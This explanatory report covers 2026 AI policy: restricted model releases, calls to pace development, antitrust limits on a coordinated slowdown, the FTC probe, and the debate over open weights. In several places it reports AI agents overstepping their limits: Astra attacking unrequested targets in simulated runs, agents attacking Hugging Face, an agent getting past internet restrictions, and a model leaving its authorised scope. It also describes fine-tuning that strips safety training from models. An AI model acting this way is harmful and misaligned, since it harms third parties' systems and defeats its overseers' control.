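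Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model because of an export order. The loss was involuntary, so it isn't evidence of restraint, but it is relevant to the accusation of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process that keeps cheaper generic drugs off the market. A company with that much influence over its regulator would be unlikely to have its models blocked first while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs. However, the export order differs from the testing system Amodei wanted, which could still favour large companies.

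The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, divided customers more precisely. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, they are the same model with different safeguards. Most customers can buy most of the model's capabilities through Fable 5.1, which refuses high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Vetted users of Mythos 5.1 face fewer limits.

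### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar division in September. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI worried that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions by itself.

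The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's previous model. This is good evidence for the second worry, but limiting access mainly helps with the first, because a trusted customer's model can also do something the customer never asked for.

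American officials have provided less public evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but would not say what that involved.

OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. Only a small group of testers got the full hacking functions, but OpenAI said others could get them later through Daybreak Blue, a scheme for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The limits therefore kept the riskiest functions from most customers while creating a premium product for a few.

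### From an employees' petition to the White House

Limited releases slow the spread of a new ability but not its development. In July employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for slower progress. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said more cautiously that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

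It is hard to tell what the signatories stood to gain, since many AI employees own shares in their employers. Those shares would probably lose value if only their own company slowed down, but they might gain value if all its main competitors did too. Jacob Coxon's motive is clearer because speaking out cost him money. He resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. His resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's own motives.

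In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over computers across the internet. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

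Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include stopping training. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Third, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

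Commercial interest explains some of these answers better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and stood to gain if the ranking stayed as it was, while Meta needed to catch up. Musk's xAI was also behind, yet he supported the proposal, as he had supported SB 1047. Zuckerberg also had a fair point, because a company can delay a model it thinks is unsafe without asking competitors to do the same.

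On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures restricts how fast a company can develop AI, and the accord is voluntary, so it places no obligations on companies that didn't sign. Like the companies' own safety policies, the accord might weaken the demand for a law.

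In November, Amodei (2026) praised the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but still asked for legislation. His outline included risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

### Why an agreement on pace raises an antitrust question

Suppose two companies earn $2 billion each if both race to build better models, and $3 billion each if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns nothing and the other earns $4 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $2 billion. An agreement to slow down would earn each company $1 billion more, and it might make everyone else safer.

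The same numbers could describe two companies agreeing to keep their prices high, which is why such agreements can raise problems under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it might prevent a coordinated pause. Companies that jointly hold back new models may be agreeing to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

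Safety is a weak defence even then. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court answered that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that only Congress can make an exception.

AI companies face less legal risk when they discuss dangers than when they agree on how fast to develop AI. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worried that fear of antitrust law could deter useful cooperation, such as joint testing. A related article in Lawfare suggests that regulators could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks the companies already have more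 freedom to cooperate than people assume.

Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one and said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Lehane was probably right that conversations didn't need a waiver, but Amodei's second step also included limits on progress, which go well beyond talking. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

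Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His concern makes economic sense, because regulations could keep out new competitors, and the exemption could let existing companies stop competing with each other.

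### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. On 30 September, Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the FTC's investigation into AI companies came one day after the White House accord. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the investigation in the summer.

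Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC's investigation concerns risks to consumers. A separate inquiry in 2024 examined how cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic affected competition. The current investigation is therefore unlikely to settle whether a slowdown would create a cartel.

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public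 the same day, and warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change its models. The FTC is also investigating METR. By early November it had announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

Ferguson has said that records of the incidents showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That appears to contradict Amodei, who wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Both could be right, because an agent told to get the highest possible score may break into another company's computers to achieve it.

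### Pauses, revenue and market shares

OpenAI slowed its work several times without an antitrust exemption. In August it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. After an agent got past its internet restrictions in September, the company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

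A company that discusses danger only to hinder its competitors would probably not do this. But OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons, since an agent that attacks strangers' computers risks lawsuits and worries customers. It is also unclear how much money the pauses cost. News reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. The second figure came from unnamed sources, so the increase is uncertain, but neither figure suggests a large loss.

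Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it has failed to, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. Anthropic probably lost some sales by limiting the release of Mythos Preview, but it also gained publicity and closer ties with large customers, so the net cost is unknown.

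Critics have better evidence that a joint slowdown would benefit the leading developers. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

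How much a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on which companies it limits. If the leader scores 100 on some scale of ability and gains 10 points a year, a challenger that scores 90 and gains 15 catches up in two years. A rule limiting everyone to 5 points a year would keep the challenger 10 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule limited only the leader, the challenger would catch up in one year.

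A post on Anthropic's behalf, reproduced by The Code, says the company tries to propose measures that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones, such as stricter tests for the most capable models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects heavy regulation to favour large companies because only they can afford it. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in July. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, so a law requiring evaluation on that scale would need an exemption for smaller firms.

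The market was already concentrated before these restrictions began. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Even if hundreds of tiny firms shared the rest, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be about 0.28, well above the 0.18 at which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. But the leader had changed within two years, since Menlo's figures for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI and 12% for Anthropic. Because the lead can change that quickly, a rule that froze the ranking would benefit whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

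These estimates are too old to show how the events of 2026 affected competition. In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw more danger of monopoly in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

Prices are also inconclusive. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of text it reads and $50 per million it writes. Nobody can tell from these prices what Anthropic would have charged without the restrictions, or what its partners pay for the less restricted version. If American companies slowed down together and raised their prices, some customers would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models, which would limit how much the companies could charge.

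## The case for restricting open weights and the measurement of marginal risk

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose who used their strongest hacking tools in 2026 because they had kept the models' weights private. If either company had published its weights, anyone could have removed the limits. The argument for restricting open weights is based on this loss of control.

### From removable safeguards to mass harm

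People who favour restrictions make four claims: users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the developer can't see what they do with it, nobody can undo the release, and some models could help people kill on a large scale. The first three would be true even of a harmless model, so the case for restriction depends on the fourth.

Strong evidence shows that users can remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 to undo a closed model's safety training, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples through OpenAI's API. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Of the two companies, only OpenAI could still respond, by changing its fine-tuning service.

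Monitoring open-weight models for misuse is difficult but not always impossible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people run these models through a hosting company, which knows what it is running and could help the developer look for misuse. Someone planning an attack can avoid this by running the model on their own hardware. Developers of closed models also struggle to recognise misuse, because a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from its owner or from a criminal.

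The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that governments set up after the Bletchley Park summit. It notes that deleting a dangerous model from hosting sites still keeps many casual users from getting it, though not determined ones. Licences give little extra protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

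Keeping weights private also carries risk, because they might be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. A thief would get a more capable model than most open-weight releases and could remove its safeguards, as can be done with open-weight models.

### What people gain from open weights

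Kapoor and colleagues list research that depended on open weights, including methods for marking AI-written text and for explaining how a model computes its answers. Other researchers used open-weight models to find attacks that also worked on closed ones. This helped developers of closed models learn about their models' weaknesses, but criminals can use the same method. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some questions require the training data as well as the weights, such as whether a model exaggerates a bias in that data.

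Local control matters most to organisations with confidential records. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and fine-tune it on patients' notes without sending the notes to another company. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that its developer had no commercial reason to improve for them. Users can also decide what the model should refuse to discuss, a decision the developer makes for a closed model.

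Open weights also increase competition, but they do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured most of the economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national incomes, but ordinary software is only an indirect guide to the value of AI models.

The benefits may be greatest in countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation usually has to run a small model on ordinary computers or send its data abroad. Gomes has a stake in this as an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, but the shortage of chips is easy to confirm.

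### How to measure marginal risk

To weigh these benefits against the dangers, someone has to measure how much danger a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed doing this in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
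5. Consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result of the fourth step depends on what the open-weight model is compared with. It may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that an assessment should test the closed model's safeguards instead of assuming that they work.

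They tried the framework on two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other tools for this, and defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious flaws, so an open-weight model of similar ability would need a new assessment.

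They found a considerable marginal risk for the second threat, fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software already made such images possible, but open-weight image generators made them much easier to produce. Users could train a model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there had already been several real cases. So in early 2024 the clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerned sexual abuse, although much of the policy debate was about weapons.

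Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. Their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, cover dangers nobody has thought of, or deal with AI systems escaping human control, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release a model.

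The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, all of which had an interest in openness. Its funders were Schmidt Futures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a Stanford University programme. A framework under which critics must prove added harm suits companies that publish weights. But the comparison it requires is ordinary scientific practice, and the authors reached an unfavourable conclusion about open-weight image generators when they applied it.

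### Early tests on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the usual example of mass harm. Making one requires materials and laboratory skill as well as information, and controls on buying materials already exist. A model that only repeats what is in a library therefore adds little risk. It would add much more if it could guide an untrained person through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn.

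In an early test, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon in which participants pretended to be terrorists and asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The original version usually refused, but a version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such weapons, however strong the original safeguards.

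The test showed that removing safeguards made a difference, but it had no group that used only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues objected that without such a group, nobody could tell how much the model had added to what participants could have found with a search engine. The hackathon also tested an existing model, so it could not establish what future ones would do. Several of the researchers worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics, and the main author later joined Anthropic. These ties are a reason to examine the conclusion closely, but the missing comparison would weaken the study whoever ran it.

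In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). The models of that time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI's own trial, published the same month, compared people with and without GPT-4 and found small improvements that were not statistically significant.

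Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the results of the RAND study and a second study as conclusive. RAND recruited only 15 groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying one out, and a model that doesn't help an expert write a plan might still help a beginner in a laboratory.

RAND's head had called for AI licensing, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work that included AI and biosecurity. RAND still published a result that weakened the case for restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with critics' view that this money would lead it to exaggerate the danger. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing its own product in its trial and stood to gain from a reassuring result.

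### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

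Participants attempted five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They had 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The main question was how many would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

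| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers expected | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people succeeded that the estimate is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

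There were some signs that AI helped. On average, the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Four of the tasks had 22 intermediate steps between them, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they chose this combined analysis after the trial, when they knew the main result was uninformative.

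The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

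The trial compared AI with the internet, which gives a regulator only part of the information needed about open weights. All the models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the main ones were closed. The companies had switched off the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, which made the models more like an open-weight model with weak safeguards. But no third group used the normal, filtered versions, so the trial couldn't measure how much risk an open release would add when people already have closed models.

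The results are also old by the standards of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. This statement concerns trained teams, so it doesn't contradict a trial of novices. Zhang proposes that researchers state in advance which attackers they are testing for, including their skills, money and time. Otherwise, readers may assume that a reassuring result from a trial of students applies to all attackers.

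The trial is less outdated as a guide to open-weight models, because they trail the best closed ones. Zhang reports that an open-weight model released by DeepSeek in December 2025 matched or beat GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Trial participants had access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks. If the DeepSeek model is also about as good as GPT-5 at giving laboratory advice, the trial gives a rough idea of what some open-weight models could do for a novice in early 2026. It is a much poorer guide to a future open-weight model with the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026.

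The main funder with a commercial interest was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, which supports pandemic prevention work, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that approved publication, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. It is hard to say which result the industry would have preferred, because evidence of danger would have supported limits on open weights but also embarrassed the companies whose models provided the help.

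### Who has to prove what

With evidence this uncertain, much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues would consider restrictions if research showed a significant marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to publish a powerful model's weights only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. If a trial were inconclusive, developers could release the weights under the first approach but not under the second.

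The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a regulator that wrongly delays a release can allow it later. However, current tests are much better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that a model doesn't have one. A strict demand for proof could therefore block every powerful open-weight model, including many that would do no serious harm. Researchers, hospitals and small companies also lose the use of a model while its release is delayed.

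The US government took a position between the two in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in response to an order from President Biden. The report concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open-weight models of the time, but did not rule out future restrictions.

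The NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence about the risks of open-weight and closed models and compare it with thresholds for action. If the evidence crossed a threshold, officials could restrict access to a model's weights or take some other measure. This approach is of little use unless officials see the danger before someone publishes the model.

The NTIA sold no models, but it belonged to an administration that wanted American AI companies to succeed. President Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight releases that July. Zhang found in 2026 that governments recognised restriction as a strong safeguard but had no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

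### Small risks that add up

Even an accurate measurement of marginal risk can mislead officials if they consider one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 10% compared with existing models. Ten successive releases at that limit could multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

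Each release becomes part of the baseline for measuring the marginal risk of the next. A regulator could instead compare every model with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2023, or set a limit on total risk. But with a fixed baseline, the regulator would blame a developer for dangers it didn't create. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, whichever goes second adds almost no risk, and blocking it would protect nobody. A regulator can use a moving baseline to measure what one release changes, and a fixed one to track whether society's defences are keeping up.

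Kapoor and Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework, seem to accept this problem. Both belonged to the writing group for the report by Bengio and colleagues. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped run the project, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face all reviewed the report. This range of interests makes a hidden commercial bias less likely, though it may also explain why the report recommends no particular policy.

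### How much time a restriction might buy

If open-weight models always trail closed ones, governments can see a dangerous ability in a closed model first and prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, using 2025 data from Epoch's index, which combines 39 tests of ability.

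These estimates may already be out of date, and the gap may be smaller in a dangerous subject than it is on average. The open-weight gpt-oss model that OpenAI prepared in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, as the FrontierMath dispute showed. But it publishes its index, so other researchers can compare the result with their own tests.

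The time that a restriction would gain can be much shorter than the lag. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, an American company is ready to publish an open-weight model with the same ability in September, and a Chinese company is ready in November. Without a ban, defenders have eight months to prepare. An American ban gives them two more. If the Chinese company is ready first, the ban gains no time. Chinese developers had become especially important providers of open-weight models by early 2026, so a purely American restriction might gain little time.

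An international restriction could last longer, but every country with a capable developer would have to agree to it. It would also have to remain effective despite theft and falling costs, since an ability that only a few companies can afford to develop this year may be affordable for many more in three years.

The value of extra months also depends on the threat. Software companies can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears, as the partners in Project Glasswing tried to do. A two-month delay could give them time to protect many systems, although some owners would fail to install the repairs. Biological defences usually take longer. In two months, a government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but it couldn't build new vaccine factories.

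### Whether restriction displaces the risk

Gomes argues that restricting open weights might make AI less safe if governments offer no good alternative. People who lose access would use unofficial copies, depend on foreign cloud companies or turn to developers outside Western regulation. In each case, authorities would find it harder to see what these users were doing.

His evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. After the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but neither involved a limit on publishing weights. The smuggling figure also doesn't show that the export controls failed, because we don't know how many chips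 would have reached the same buyers without them.

The argument is stronger for ordinary users than for attackers. A hospital that can't get a new American open-weight model will probably use a Chinese one or pay for a closed service. The hospital never posed a danger, so the restriction only makes its work harder or more expensive. An attacker will also switch if an equally capable model is available, and then the restriction achieves nothing. But if no other developer has published a model with the dangerous ability, the attacker can't download one elsewhere.

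Displacement is therefore a good objection to broad limits on models that already have many substitutes, but a much weaker objection to delaying the first open-weight model that could help someone cause a pandemic. A rule based only on size or cost could easily cover both kinds of model. A rule based on tests of dangerous abilities would separate them better if the tests were reliable.

Gomes wants governments to regulate the computing hardware instead. Chips would check and record whether large AI workloads met agreed rules, and an international organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This might limit dangerous uses of weights that anyone can download. It would not cover the millions of chips already in use at first, which Gomes partly acknowledges when discussing the transition from older hardware. Chips that report on their owners' work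 could also reduce the privacy that attracts hospitals and governments to open weights.

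## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and safeguards built into open weights

Developers can also make open weights less dangerous. OpenAI first tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into several paragraphs of plausible text.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with about 1.5 billion, to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published the second version in May and the third in August, when it said that a research partner's findings or misuse of that third version could still change its plans for the largest. It published the largest in November. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to study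 risks and benefits as the models got larger.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers soon replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy to defy OpenAI. He later changed his mind, but that August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

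When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a model without a release. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous. OpenAI expected more misuse once models wrote more reliably. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw GPT-2 as a way to create examples researchers could learn from when the stakes were higher.

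Profit doesn't explain the delay in releasing GPT-2 well, since OpenAI eventually gave the whole model away. Profit is harder to rule out as a motive for withholding GPT-3, the much larger successor from 2020. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, which it said would pay for research and let it respond to misuse. From then on, its safety argument and its business interests both favored withholding weights, and it released no more language model weights until August 2025.

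### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell them. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. The smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Competition from China was an important reason for OpenAI to release gpt-oss. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Days later Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, adding that not all his colleagues agreed. When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI promoted it as an American model built on democratic values. That suited the Trump administration, which had encouraged open-weight releases in its AI Action Plan two weeks earlier. However, OpenAI had already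 announced in March that it intended to release an open-weight model.

Releasing gpt-oss probably cost OpenAI little revenue. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models, on reasoning and coding tests. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, so paying customers still got a clearly better model. A bank that refuses to send its data to OpenAI would not have bought API access anyway, and with gpt-oss it could build on OpenAI's technology instead of a competitor's. This reasoning fits the facts, but no public record shows that it drove the decision. The release also complicates the theory that closed developers want governments to restrict open weights, because OpenAI now had its own reason to keep such releases legal.

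In its safety case, OpenAI claimed that an attacker could not train gpt-oss to reach the "High" level of danger in the company's safety policy, and that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In July Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once released.

### Training the model to do harm

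Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests, but anyone can modify an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore tested modified versions. They made private copies of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused, then trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking.

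OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget could cover the computing needed to train gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An attacker with that much money would mainly lack OpenAI's data, its staff and the results of its failed experiments.

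For biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed o3 model to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison for gpt-oss. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models.

| Test of the specially trained gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against human experts |
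|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the 80% baseline |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | About level | Above the 20% baseline |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the 54% baseline |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Higher | Below the 36.4% baseline |
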